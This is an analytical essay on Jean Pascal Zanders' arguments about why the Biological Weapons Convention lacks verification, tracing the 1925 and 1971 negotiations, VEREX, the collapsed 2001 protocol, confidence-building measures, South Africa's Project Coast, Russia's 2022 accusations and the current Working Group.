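# Jean Pascal Zanders on verification and compliance under the Biological Weapons Convention

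## Why does the Biological Weapons Convention have no verification system?

Jean Pascal Zanders is a Belgian researcher on chemical and biological weapons who founded and runs The Trench, a website and consultancy on disarmament. According to The Trench's *Biography*, he led the chemical and biological warfare project at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute from 1996 to 2003, directed the BioWeapons Prevention Project in Geneva until 2008, and then worked at the European Union Institute for Security Studies in Paris until 2013. Since 2009 he has also taken part in meetings on the biological and chemical weapons treaties as an expert with the Belgian and EU delegations.

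The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins (poisons that living organisms make) except for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. The treaty bans weapons and delivery equipment for such agents outright. Members had to destroy any they held, or convert them to peaceful use, within nine months of joining. The text does not explicitly ban use, but members agreed at their 1996 Review Conference that use would also violate the treaty. Kiribati became the 189th member on 20 May 2025 (Zanders, 2025, *A tale of two anniversaries and the future of biological weapons control*).

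The BWC has no verification system, meaning no agreed procedures for gathering and judging information to decide whether a state is keeping its obligations. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors and a permanent organisation in The Hague. The BWC has a conference roughly every five years, yearly reports called confidence-building measures, and a support unit. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) put the unit's staff at three people in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*. The Soviet Union ran a large illegal weapons programme while it was a member, and Russia admitted this only in the early 1990s.

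In *Enforcing non-proliferation* (2006), Zanders explains how the convention came to have no verification system, beginning well before the treaty. He wrote the study with the microbiologist Kathryn Nixdorff, who contributed the chapter on science.

### A ban defined by purpose

In 1925 the League of Nations held a conference in Geneva on the arms trade. Zanders' *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (The Trench, 2015) recounts how the American delegate, Senator Theodore Burton, proposed to forbid exports of poison gas, and Poland asked that the same rule cover bacteriological weapons. The difficulty was that the same materials serve peaceful and hostile ends, a problem now called dual use. A technical committee consulted scientists, including Professor Mayer of the Collège de France, who said there was very little difference between manufacturing medicines and manufacturing war gases. The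 committee concluded that in most cases states could not ban the trade in practice. Its rapporteur added that a ban would leave countries without a chemical industry dangerously exposed to those that had one. The conference settled for the Geneva Protocol, which outlaws the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but leaves states free to make and store them.

To ban possession as well, diplomats needed a definition of the weapon. League of Nations committees worked on one for the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 to 1934. They considered defining the banned agents by list, by toxicity and by chemical structure, and rejected all three. Experts from ten countries warned in the League's *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932) that any list "would very soon require to be amended". Ordinary research would turn up new poisons, and chemists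 would find peaceful uses for old ones.

The solution was to define the ban by purpose. *A Century of Chemical Weapons* (Zanders, 2015), a set of slides for a conference in Ypres, reproduces part of a British draft convention of 1933. The draft forbade states to make, trade or hold dual-use substances "with intent to use them in violation of the prohibition" on chemical warfare. It also banned outright any substance suited only to chemical warfare, apart from quantities for research and protective experiments. Zanders nonetheless regards the version corrected that April as the first statement of what specialists call the general purpose criterion. Under this criterion, an agent's legality depends on the purpose for which someone holds it, not on whether it appears on a list.

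The BWC rests on the same criterion, which Zanders credits with two strengths. The criterion covers agents that nobody has yet discovered or engineered. It also works for pathogens, which no treaty could ban as such because they occur in nature.

An inspector who finds a culture of anthrax bacteria has to infer its purpose from quantities, equipment, records and the rest of the site, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory would both hold such a culture. Quantities are a poor guide, since a state needs only a small starting stock from which to grow more. Some defensive work also comes very close to what the convention prohibits. Zanders' examples are releasing pathogens in the open air to improve detectors and modifying microbes to see whether existing medicines still work against them. Both can be done for honest defensive reasons but yield knowledge that an attacker would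 want.

The League of Nations' experts had already asked how to supervise a similar ban on chemicals. They thought factory inspection was possible in theory but objectionable in practice. Inspectors would have to watch almost the whole chemical industry and would expose manufacturing secrets. They could still miss a state that stockpiled half-finished products or kept spare parts to expand its plants. Nearly seventy years later, the American pharmaceutical industry raised the same objection about secrets.

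A ban defined by purpose can still be verified. The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses the general purpose criterion, and it has a working inspectorate. Its negotiators added lists of chemicals of particular concern to guide the inspectors, without letting the lists define the ban. There were also stockpiles and factories whose destruction clearly had to be monitored. In The Trench's *Aiming for a future verification system for the BTWC*, the text of a November 2024 talk, Zanders points out that nobody in the chemical talks opposed verifying that destruction. The BWC's negotiators also required states to destroy their weapons, but they created nothing to oversee the destruction, so they never had to work out what verification was for.

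### What the 1971 text left out

Governments had doubts about verifying a ban on biological weapons before the Convention existed. When West Germany joined the Western European Union, a defence pact, in 1954, it promised not to acquire biological weapons. The pact's arms control agency had the right to inspect, but by 1967 it had not used that right for biological weapons because the governments could not agree on detailed rules.

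Britain submitted a draft convention on 10 July 1969 that relied on complaints instead of routine inspections. A state that believed it had suffered a biological attack could complain to the UN Secretary-General and ask for an investigation, with a report to the Security Council. A state that suspected another breach, such as secret production, could complain to the Security Council and request an investigation. Britain revised the draft in August 1970 and attached a Security Council resolution that would have required all UN members, including those outside the treaty, to cooperate.

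In the spring of 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical ones. It then agreed on a text with the United States that dropped the British procedures and allowed the talks to finish quickly. A member may still complain to the Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. The procedure is the same for an attack as for any other breach, and only treaty members must cooperate. France and Sweden were among the states so disappointed that they put off joining.

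Zanders argues that the scepticism of those years does not seem to have come from a belief that such a ban was inherently unverifiable. He points instead to Cold War ideology, the limits of satellites and remote sensing, and most states' reluctance to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories and military sites. The British record does not fit this explanation well. *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes 2023), a chronology by the head of the treaty's support unit, quotes the British delegate as saying on the day of the 1969 draft that verification in the usual sense was "simply not possible" for biological warfare. The delegate explained that hostile and medical agents were generally indistinguishable, and that a state could secretly make a militarily significant quantity in a building the size of a large garage. Britain had given up on verification proper and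 wanted some other deterrent, so it proposed complaints and investigations, which the superpowers struck out in 1971.

### VEREX and the merged lists

The end of the Cold War led states to reconsider verification. At the Third Review Conference in 1991, almost every state that spoke in the opening debate wanted measures to verify compliance with the treaty, though almost all of them also called verification difficult or impossible. The United States warned that an ineffective system could create false confidence and so help states that cheat. No state opposed a study, however, and the conference set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times between March 1992 and September 1993 (the 2006 text misprints the last year as 2003).

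The experts assessed 21 measures, 12 off-site and 9 on-site. They judged 14 useful to varying degrees and 7 of rather limited use.

| | Useful to varying degrees | Of rather limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site | Monitoring of publications; monitoring of legislation; data on transfers and production; information sharing between states; declarations; auditing | Exchange visits; satellites; aircraft; ground-based surveillance; observation; sampling |
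| On-site | Interviews; visual inspection; identification of key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examination; continuous monitoring by instruments; continuous monitoring by staff | Exchange visits under international arrangements |

Six of the seven weak measures were off-site, including all three kinds of remote sensing. This matches the experts' general view that on-site work had more value. Revill and colleagues note that commercial satellites of the time could resolve only about 5 to 10 metres, and a fermenter inside a building would not show up at any resolution. Most of the evaluations also stated that measures would work better in combination.

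Zanders' most distinctive claim is that the way VEREX arrived at its list had lasting effects. At the first session, states sorted their proposals under the separate prohibitions in the treaty's first article: development, production and acquisition, and stockpiling and retention. The chairman then merged the three lists into one. Nobody seems to have objected, but Zanders, drawing on research by Iris Hunger of the Hamburg Centre for Biological Arms Control, thinks the merger went against two decades of expert opinion. He writes that it "may well help to explain" an imbalance in the later draft protocol, the agreement meant to add verification to the treaty. The draft had many detailed provisions on civilian research and development but hardly any on work with aerosols, open-air testing, stockpiling or weaponisation, the step that turns an agent into a usable weapon.

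Zanders offers this as a partial explanation, and it is plausible as one. Delegates with a separate list for stockpiling have to ask which measures would reveal a stockpile. With a single list, they can skip that question and focus on laboratories and factories, which are numerous and easy to name. This imbalance also matters because a system that concentrates on civilian biology has to judge the hardest cases. A vaccine plant is ambiguous in a way that an open-air test of a pathogen from a bomblet is not.

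But the evidence that the merger caused the imbalance is thin. Zanders shows that the merger came before the imbalance, but he cites no negotiator who dropped a proposal on aerosols or testing because the lists had gone. VEREX's mandate, which Feakes reproduces, explicitly covered weapons, equipment and means of delivery as well as agents, so the merger did not exclude weaponisation. Different negotiators then worked on the protocol for more than six years and could have restored the distinction.

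There are other possible explanations. Zanders names the turn from disarmament to non-proliferation. Western states reasoned that there were no declared biological weapons left to destroy, so they concentrated on keeping the technology from spreading. Another possible explanation is that negotiators modelled their work on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has extensive rules for civilian industry. In The Trench's *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group*, Zanders introduces a history by Robert Mathews, a scientific adviser to the Australian delegations, who recalls that many wanted to use that treaty as a blueprint. Military secrecy may also have mattered, since the United States was anxious to protect information about its biodefence. Minutes or drafts from 1995 to 1997 could settle how much the merger mattered if they showed how proposals on testing and weaponisation were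 dropped.

### The draft protocol and its collapse

VEREX's final report was more positive than most people had expected, but it obscured a disagreement about what "verification" meant. The disagreement became public in September 1994, when the treaty's members held a special conference to consider the report. In 20 of the 25 opening statements, delegations said that VEREX had proved verification feasible. The European Union proposed a working group on verification. Two days later the United States formally objected to the free use of the word, recalled that VEREX had struggled to tell peaceful from hostile activities, and asked the conference to speak of "strengthening" the treaty and "compliance enhancement". China, India, Indonesia and Iran also had doubts about the technical means. By the end of the decade Western diplomats joked about the "V-word".

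The conference created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures" for a legally binding instrument. Many states wanted something like the chemical treaty. According to Zanders, the disagreement of 1994 is why they ended up with a draft for building confidence through transparency instead.

The group met 24 times between January 1995 and August 2001 and produced more than 200 pages. The system in them had three parts:

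- **Declarations.** Each state would first have reported its past offensive and defensive programmes. Every year after that it would have declared its biodefence work, its high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. The forms asked about capabilities more than amounts, again because a small culture is enough to start production.
- **Visits.** Staff of a new international organisation would have checked the declarations through randomly selected visits, voluntary assistance visits and procedures for clarifying a declaration. There could be at most 120 random visits a year worldwide and at most seven in any one country.
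- **Investigations.** Teams would have looked into suspected attacks in the field and suspected violations at facilities. The negotiators never settled who could authorise an investigation or how a team would carry it out.

The random visits would have been sparse. Sims (2001), in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, counted 143 treaty members that June. If all of them had joined the protocol, 120 visits a year would have averaged less than one per country, and a country with hundreds of relevant sites would have received at most seven. The visits might have kept declarations accurate, but they could not have found a hidden programme. The draft relied on investigations for that, and the rules for those were still not settled.

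By then the negotiators' working draft, the "rolling text", was full of square brackets around disputed wording. Revill and colleagues counted 1,222 opening brackets in the last version. In spring 2001 the chairman, Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary, tried to break the deadlock with his own "composite text", which offered a compromise on each point. Some states accepted it as a basis for further talks, but in May China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka called for a return to the rolling text. The United States rejected the compromise on 25 July, and the group ended its last session without even agreeing on a report.

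The American government objected that the draft's measures were too weak and would not serve the country's security. This repeated the 1991 warning that a weak system is worse than none, although the United States had itself spent years resisting the word "verification". Zanders also cites the Bush administration's ideological distrust of security treaties and the lessons it drew from the Soviet programme and from Iraq, where UN inspectors with unprecedented access had been unable to resolve the questions about biological weapons. American drug and biotechnology companies feared for their trade secrets. They remembered a 1990s arrangement between Russia, Britain and the United States, under which Russian visitors had demanded and obtained entry to a commercial pharmaceutical plant in America, then claimed back in Moscow that it was making biological weapons.

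Zanders blames other countries as well as the United States. In 2006 he judged several members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a caucus of mostly developing countries, "equally responsible for procrastination" in the Ad Hoc Group. They and the Western states had fought for years over export controls, which many developing countries saw as a way to keep biotechnology from them. In the 2024 talk he calls the American announcement a catastrophic blow, but points to the brackets as proof that the participants remained far apart anyway.

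Revill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Two of the three took part in the negotiations. They write that the American rejection "catalysed" the collapse, that it hardly surprised the other delegations, and that other major powers shared the concerns to some extent. They say less about delay by non-aligned states and more about quiet reluctance among powerful ones. They also think the group was still some way from a robust verification system when the talks ended.

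Sims, however, wrote on the eve of the last session that most of the fifty or so governments that regularly took part in the negotiation were broadly ready to conclude a protocol that year. His judgement weakens the argument from the brackets, which measure disagreement over the rolling text. Tóth had written the composite text to get past those disputes, and a state can defend its brackets until the last session and still sign a compromise. The joint statement of May 2001 is better evidence that the deal was in trouble before the United States acted, since it came from seven governments that had expected the compromise and wanted to return to the old draft. Nobody found out whether those seven would have held out alone if Washington had been in favour and most other governments had been ready to sign.

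## Can voluntary reports and national measures replace verification?

After the protocol talks collapsed in 2001, BWC members had one formal tool for transparency, the yearly confidence-building measures (CBMs). Members had agreed on the first set at their 1986 Review Conference to make up for the lack of a verification system, and they expanded it in 1991. The aim was to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about peaceful work that others might mistake for a weapons programme.

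### The yearly reports

Members last revised the forms in 2011. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), the forms now cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication of research, legislation, past offensive and defensive programmes, and vaccine plants. Each state's report on the previous calendar year is due by 15 April. Zanders described reporting as an obligation in 2006, but in 2023 he wrote that it is not legally required, though many members see it as a political requirement.

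In the 2006 study by Zanders and Nixdorff, Zanders reports that 53 of 138 members submitted returns in 1996, 33 of 152 in 2003 and 45 of 155 in 2005. Only 22 states reported every year from 1999 to 2003. Many more members now report. In *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, Zanders (2023) gives a figure of 99 out of 184 for 2022. The support unit received a record 113 returns in 2024, from about 60 per cent of members. By 12 September 2025 it had received 108 for that year and expected a new record.

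Zanders offered several reasons for the poor figures of the early 2000s. States probably lost interest between 1996 and 2001 because they expected the protocol to bring compulsory declarations. Many governments also lacked the staff to collect the information. At seminars in South Africa, officials responsible for the treaty complained that they did not know all the relevant companies and institutions in their own countries. Of the 98 treaty members in the Non-Aligned Movement, 82 submitted nothing between 2000 and 2005. Reading the returns also took resources, since states could file in any of six languages and the UN did not translate them.

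The forms added to the confusion. On one, states report the total staff of a biodefence facility and then the number of contractors, but it is unclear whether the total should include contractors. States interpret this differently, so their biodefence figures are hard to compare. A state with nothing new to declare can file a short form saying so, and may then fail to mention that it has closed a programme it once reported.

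Drawing on research by Marie-Isabelle Chevrier and Iris Hunger, Zanders also argues that the returns hardly change what governments think of each other. A distrusted state gains little from an accurate and complete return because others will assume it is misleading, while a trusted state loses little from an incomplete one. States in between can improve their standing only through years of consistent reporting, and a gap may deepen suspicion. A return from another continent also has little bearing on most governments' security. No international organisation checks the returns, and the treaty has no penalty for a false one.

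The rise in participation since then best fits the explanation that members lacked the capacity to report. In an August 2025 briefing, transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), Feakes of the support unit said that the unit had run 55 training activities for 1,888 people since 2022, and that the number of members that had never reported had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35. Training cannot explain all of the rise, because returns were already rising before 2022. But the forms have changed little since 1991 and still nobody checks the returns, so neither clearer forms nor better checking can explain the increase.

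Governments still take little interest in each other's returns. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit polled about 60 of the officials who handle treaty matters for their governments. Some 59 per cent said they never or hardly ever looked at other countries' returns, and 7 per cent said they did so regularly. Zanders' point about threat perceptions is therefore a better explanation of why states do not read the returns than of why they do not file them. In the same poll, 77 per cent saw value in discussing the returns collectively, but members have no procedure for doing so.

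Outsiders can do little of this work because about 65 per cent of the states that reported in 2025 let only other member states see their reports. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list restricted access, low participation, scarce analysis and doubts about accuracy as limits on the system. Feakes told the Working Group that CBMs were no substitute for verification and had not been designed to assess compliance.

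### Project Coast

Zanders cites two countries that filed misleading returns. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, declared purely defensive work. South Africa concealed Project Coast, its military programme on chemical and biological weapons.

The programme began in 1981 under the apartheid government. Gould (2006), in *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981-1995*, says it aimed to develop new irritant and incapacitating agents, covert weapons for assassinating opponents of apartheid, and protective equipment for troops in Angola. Wouter Basson drove the work and reported to a military management committee. Rappert, Tandwa and Gould, in *Verification and Transparency*, add that the programme developed ways of delivering anthrax and cholera to kill enemies of the state. Its scientists also tried and failed to make an anti-fertility vaccine for use on black women.

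In its 1994 return, South Africa stated that it had done no offensive biological weapons work. Gould, a former researcher for South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, dates the end of the programme to 1993, while UNIDIR's *Project Coast* puts the formal end in 1995, so the programme had either just closed or still formally existed when the government denied it. Zanders, citing a private communication from Gould, reports that in 1995 Britain and the United States privately asked South Africa for clarification and urged it to submit a credible statement. No member formally challenged the return. When Zanders wrote in 2006, the 1994 denial was still South Africa's last known declaration on past offensive work.

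Zanders concludes that some states may come to believe they can lie with impunity, while others may stop taking the returns seriously. South Africa faced no visible penalty within the treaty. Its false return did at least give Britain and the United States a written statement that they could ask South Africa to correct. But they must already have had reasons to disbelieve it that the return itself could not have supplied.

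In November 2022, The Trench published another paper on the case, written by Rappert and his two co-authors rather than by Zanders. It draws on dozens of interviews, and on focus groups, with officials, professional bodies and others. Rappert and colleagues argue that truth-telling and transparency were not the main sources of confidence in South Africa's commitment to the treaty. Many interviewees found limits on transparency acceptable. UNIDIR takes nearly the opposite view, crediting the government's openness about the programme with giving South Africa a leading role in talks to strengthen the convention.

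Investigators in South Africa uncovered many facts about the programme, so openness may well have helped. Yet other states trust the country even though the programme's extent is still unclear. This supports Zanders' view that only a broad change in a state's behaviour removes distrust. It also means that confidence can grow without verification.

### Who must comply, and who judges?

At a workshop in Brussels in April 2014 for officials from 16 EU countries, Zanders argued that the annual meetings held since the protocol failed had saved the convention but had also contributed to an acceptance in practice that it cannot be verified. He said the meetings had moved attention from international measures to what governments and individuals do at home, such as passing laws and securing laboratories. Zanders (2014) reports his remarks and those of the other speakers in *Enhancing BTWC Compliance*.

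Zanders then questioned what compliance means. States have obligations under the treaty's articles and have also accepted decisions at Review Conferences, but it is unclear whether all of these count equally. He asked who must comply with what, who judges compliance and with which tools, and what should follow a finding of non-compliance. These questions become harder as more people are involved. Governments bind scientists and companies by law and try to win their support for the treaty, but many governments refuse to give them a formal role in running it.

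National laws don't settle who judges a state's compliance. A government can use them to prosecute a company or a scientist, but they are little help when the government itself runs the weapons programme, as in South Africa. Workshop participants likewise distinguished implementation, which each state carries out at home, from compliance, which is a matter between states. They also complained that governments report whether they have adopted a measure but seldom how it works in practice. All EU states accept "catch-all" export controls, which cover goods that are not on any control list, but publish very little about enforcing them.

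Other speakers were more willing to propose a way forward. James Revill, then at the Harvard Sussex Program, argued that verification would force a violator to disguise its work as legitimate or hide it more deeply, which might itself create visible anomalies. He suggested starting with the least controversial articles and gradually adding stronger tools. But Judit Körömi, who had chaired the previous year's treaty meetings, saw almost no room for consensus because the most vocal states disagreed on whether measures should be binding or voluntary.

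Elisande Nexon of the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, a French think tank, presented France's proposal for peer review. A state would choose the themes and invite experts from other countries to examine how it carries out the treaty. France had held a trial in December 2013, with briefings and two site visits. Participants liked the flexibility of peer review and thought it could give states some feedback on their CBM returns, which currently receive none. But they agreed that it could not prove compliance. Visitors may confirm that a laboratory works as the host describes, but they learn nothing about any laboratory the host leaves out.

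Members still disagree about such exercises. CBW Events, a reporting service run by the analyst Richard Guthrie, noted in August 2025 that some states see them as a distraction from formal verification and others as a way to test ideas for it.

Peer review may also fail to reassure a hostile government. In 2018 Georgia and Germany reported to BWC members on a peer-review visit to the Lugar Center near Tbilisi, an American-funded public health laboratory that had faced repeated allegations of weapons research. Zanders wrote in 2023 that Georgia's transparency efforts had themselves become a target of Russian disinformation.

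### Russia's accusations of 2022

In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Russia accused it of military biological research paid for by the United States. Zanders considers the charge false and sees it as the escalation of a campaign that probably began in Georgia in 2008. Russia presented many of its documents as captured secrets, although project descriptions and budgets had been public for years on sites including the website of the American embassy in Kyiv. Russia also treated the destruction of pathogens in Ukrainian laboratories as a cover-up, but the scientists were following advice from the World Health Organization, which wanted to prevent a release if fighting reached the laboratories.

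Russia began with Article V, which commits members to consult one another about problems. Review Conferences had developed this into a formal consultative meeting, which any member can request. Cuba had requested the only earlier one, in 1997, after accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. Twelve states sent observations, and the British chairman reported that it had not been possible to reach a definitive conclusion.

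The second meeting took place in August and September 2022, with 89 members attending. Ukraine and the United States answered the questions Russia had submitted in advance, but Russia kept raising new ones. On the first day of the main session, other delegates found that Russia was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome. Think Global Health (2022) described the consultation more favourably, as a historic effort at transparency that protected the mechanism. The UN published the meeting's papers, which was some progress on openness, since those from 1997 had been confidential. Zanders objects that any substantive conclusion requires consensus, including the consent of the accuser and the accused. The disarmament lawyer Jozef Goldblat had warned in 1972 that consultation would not work between countries at war.

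In October Russia became the first state to lodge a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI. It proposed an investigative commission of the Council's members, which would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The commission would have had to report by 30 November, less than a month after the vote. The proposal needed nine votes in favour and received two, from Russia and China. Britain, France and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained.

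Zanders argues that the Council voted on a procedural matter and never took up the complaint. Part of his evidence is the president's announcement that the text had "failed to obtain the required number of votes", with no mention of a veto. This is weak evidence, because procedural and substantive proposals both need nine votes and this one got two. Lawyers for at least one permanent member also thought the matter was substantive. Zanders makes a stronger case that members have never agreed on how an Article VI investigation should work or what evidence a complaint needs.

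The dispute also exposed the limits of the CBMs. The UN's disarmament office told the Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that it had no mandate or resources to investigate. Russia replied that the office was relying on Ukraine's own returns and could not verify them. Zanders objects that this belittled the CBMs and reduced their value. Yet he himself had written in 2006 that nobody could independently confirm the returns, which is the weakness Russia was exploiting.

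Zanders proposes a full institution that can verify and investigate, with bodies able to decide by majority as well as by consensus. Britain, France and the United States suggested in the Council that Russia would reject any finding it disliked. Inspectors could not have changed that, but they could have given other governments more evidence than an office's statement that it knew of nothing. It is hard to tell how much difference this would have made in 2022, since the elected members declined to back Russia even without such evidence.

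The accusations damaged the treaty's work. *Diplomacy disrupted*, an analysis of recordings and documents from the 2022 Review Conference, found that they took up more than three hours of discussion and contributed to a stunted final document. Russia refused to let that document mention the outcomes of its two complaints, and the conference produced no formal review of how the treaty was working. SIPRI's *Chemical, biological and health security threats* records that Russia kept up the accusations in 2023, while Ukraine considered the process completed. In August 2026 Russia was still pressing the Working Group to consider its proposal to add overseas military laboratories to the CBMs, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

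### A strong norm in a weak treaty

Zanders (2025), in *Marking 50 years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, calls the treaty "intrinsically weak" without verification but considers it strong in the range of organizations it has involved. The meetings held after 2001 brought in the World Health Organization, Interpol, customs and animal health bodies, companies, research institutes and civil society groups. Many of them have since taken on some responsibility for preventing the misuse of biology. He argues that prevention no longer depends on a single treaty and is now a responsibility they all share.

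In 2014 he blamed these same meetings for the acceptance that compliance with the convention could not be verified. Both judgements can stand, since members could agree on practical cooperation partly because they had stopped arguing about inspections.

Zanders' claim that the norm against biological weapons is strong is plausible, as no government openly defends having them, but it is much weaker as evidence that states comply. The Soviet Union and South Africa both ran secret programmes while they were parties to the convention. Their secrecy suggests that exposure would have harmed them, so the norm probably had some force, but it did not stop the work. A state that successfully hides a violation will endorse the ban and file returns about peaceful research, just as a compliant state will.

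Guthrie offers better evidence in CBW Events, where he notes that biological weapons have not become as widespread as many commentators feared and gives the BWC a major part of the credit. Dozens of programmes would be harder to hide than one or two, so their apparent absence is some evidence that the weapons have not spread widely. But it cannot rule out a few well-hidden programmes, and states may have had reasons other than the BWC for not wanting such weapons.

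The networks that Zanders describes could add evidence if health agencies noticed unusual outbreaks or customs officers noticed suspicious shipments. Caitríona McLeish of the Harvard Sussex Program told the Brussels workshop that people outside government could help to gather and analyse information, the two steps that come before a judgement on compliance. Other participants warned that some governments barely tolerate independent organisations, so outside scrutiny may be weakest where it is most needed. Zanders expects bureaucratic resistance and differences in membership to make cooperation between the agencies difficult. Even if the agencies overcame those obstacles, none would have the authority to decide that a state had broken the BWC.

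## What does Zanders say states must decide before designing a verification system?

Zanders wants a permanent institution with the power to inspect and investigate, but he thinks states should answer four questions before designing it, in this order: why verify, what to verify, how to do it, and who should do it. In his November 2024 talk, which The Trench published, he says that people have made many proposals for verifying the BWC but have hardly discussed the concept behind them.

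A government must decide what it wants to find out before it can say which sites matter, and it must know the sites before it can choose between inspectors, sensors and paperwork. Zanders thinks most people go straight to choosing the tools, usually ones they know from other treaties.

### From purpose to inspectors

Almost all members accept that the treaty should be verifiable, but they disagree about why. Some see verification as a way for a state to show that it complies. Others want it to detect or deter violations and to trigger a response.

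Demonstrating compliance and detecting violations call for different systems. A state that wants to demonstrate compliance will show visitors its records and laboratories, and the visit succeeds if they leave reassured. An inspector looking for violations has to allow for a host who is lying, and so needs short-notice access and a right to visit places the host never declared. If states build only a system for demonstrating compliance, a violator could pass every visit.

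Zanders says the BWC's greatest challenge is to stop states from arming or rearming in future. He also asks governments in the Global South to state what they want from verification, because the Cold War debate dealt mainly with the security of East and West.

Deciding what to verify is difficult. The ban on weapons in Article I and the duty to destroy them in Article II do not change, but the duties to prevent proliferation (Article III) and to enforce the treaty at home (Article IV) depend on each country's laws and circumstances. The things to check will therefore differ between countries and change over time. Some states may also insist on verifying Article X, under which members promise to cooperate in peaceful biology. Inspectors would then have to judge whether countries share technology as well as whether they make weapons.

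Article I does not mention research, and Zanders asks whether a verification system should cover it anyway. He thinks this question may matter most for terrorists, criminals and rogue scientists. He leaves it open, and it is difficult because so many institutions do research. According to an article from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA (2023), about 17,000 institutions published papers on biology, broadly understood, in 2022. At the 120 random visits a year that the draft protocol allowed, inspectors would need more than 140 years to visit each institution once.

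Zanders also doubts that anyone has a clear idea of what a biological weapons programme would look like today. The old American, British and Soviet programmes may be poor guides, and a terrorist group would work quite differently.

He turns to tools only after this. Besides declarations, inspections and remote sensing, he lists artificial intelligence, open-source intelligence, methods for dealing with disinformation, and common standards for laboratories that outside bodies would certify. States could also rely on what the World Health Organization or customs authorities already do, and they would need some collective means of enforcement. The last decision is the choice of institution, which could be a dedicated organisation that works with governments, civil society and certifying agencies.

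### Adequate, effective or certain

States must also decide how sure they want to be, and Zanders offers three standards. *Adequate* verification allows some uncertainty where a violation is unlikely to create a significant security or political threat. *Effective* verification gives enough warning for others to take corrective action. *Certain* verification gives complete assurance.

Suppose a public laboratory grows anthrax bacteria to test vaccines and owns one 50-litre fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes in bulk. Under the adequate standard, officials would first ask how much harm a violation there could do. If they judged the risk low, they might settle for a yearly declaration, checked against the laboratory's publications and purchases, and an occasional visit. The other states would have accepted in advance the risk that a scientist could still grow an undeclared batch without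 anyone noticing.

The effective standard depends on time. If the staff could produce a dangerous stock of dried spores in three months, they could start and finish between two annual visits. Inspectors would therefore need something faster, such as instruments that log every run of the fermenter, notice of any purchase of drying equipment, and the right to arrive within days. Other governments would also need to be ready to act on a warning, because early notice doesn't help if they take a year to decide how to respond.

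No set of tools would meet a standard of certainty. Inspectors could live on the site and count every vial, but CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) points out that living organisms reproduce and die. This makes it hard to balance what enters a facility against what leaves it, the method inspectors use for nuclear and chemical materials. Someone could remove a few cells and grow more elsewhere. Even complete assurance about this laboratory would not show whether a secret one existed.

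States must therefore choose between adequate and effective verification. Zanders treats this choice as part of deciding what to verify, but it depends just as much on why a state wants verification. A state that wants to deter cheating needs warning in time to respond, while one that mainly wants to show good faith can accept a lower standard. Richard Guthrie observes that doubling the spending on verification does not double confidence in compliance, so governments also have to decide how much spending is enough.

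### A second treaty and an old mandate

Negotiators usually work out a treaty's prohibitions and its verification together and can trade one against the other. The BWC has been in force for five decades, and its members have added many understandings to it. Zanders expects that a verification agreement would be a separate treaty, which only some BWC members would join at first.

States that belong to both treaties might have to submit declarations under the new one and CBMs under the old one. They could lose interest in the CBMs, which would weaken them for everyone else. States would also have to decide whether the new organisation or the existing support unit would handle the submissions. Negotiators might also list states that must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has such a list and has still not entered into force.

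Zanders also worries about the mandate of the Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated the draft protocol until 2001. Members never withdrew that mandate, so some may refuse to discuss a new one and insist on resuming under the old one. The Review Conference that set up the current Working Group in 2022 stated that its decision did not "supersede, supplant or change" the earlier mandate. Guthrie of CBW Events, writing at that conference, expected the new group to raise the question of whether to return to either of the 2001 texts.

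So far the old mandate has caused less trouble than Zanders feared. By August 2025 fewer delegations were calling for a return to the old texts. A few still wanted to build on them, and those who preferred to start afresh accepted that the texts held lessons. But no one has yet tried to negotiate a legal text, and a state that dislikes a future proposal could still argue that the proper forum already exists.

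### The Working Group since 2022

The 2022 decision put verification explicitly on the BWC's agenda for the first time in 20 years, as UNIDIR (2024) notes. The conference asked the Working Group to develop measures to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures", and gave it seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance;
- scientific and technological developments;
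- confidence-building and transparency;
- compliance and verification;
- national implementation;
- assistance, response and preparedness when a violation puts a state in danger;
- organisation, institutions and finance.

The conference also asked the group for recommendations on two new bodies, one to support cooperation and one to review science. The group had 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026 and had to decide everything by consensus. The conference urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible.

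Delegates discussed compliance and verification in August 2025, and much of the debate followed Zanders' questions. According to CBW Events' *Compliance and verification* (2025), it was still unclear what counted as compliance, which obligations it covered and how much confidence states required. Delegates all accepted that no system would be perfect, but did not say how close to perfect it had to be. They agreed more on method, with broad support for states collecting data at home and declaring it to an international body for evaluation. They disagreed about what should happen next, and some had concerns about the use of open sources.

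Zanders could take this as support, since the delegates had begun to agree on a tool before they knew what it had to achieve. But it also shows that states can make some progress on tools before they agree on the purpose.

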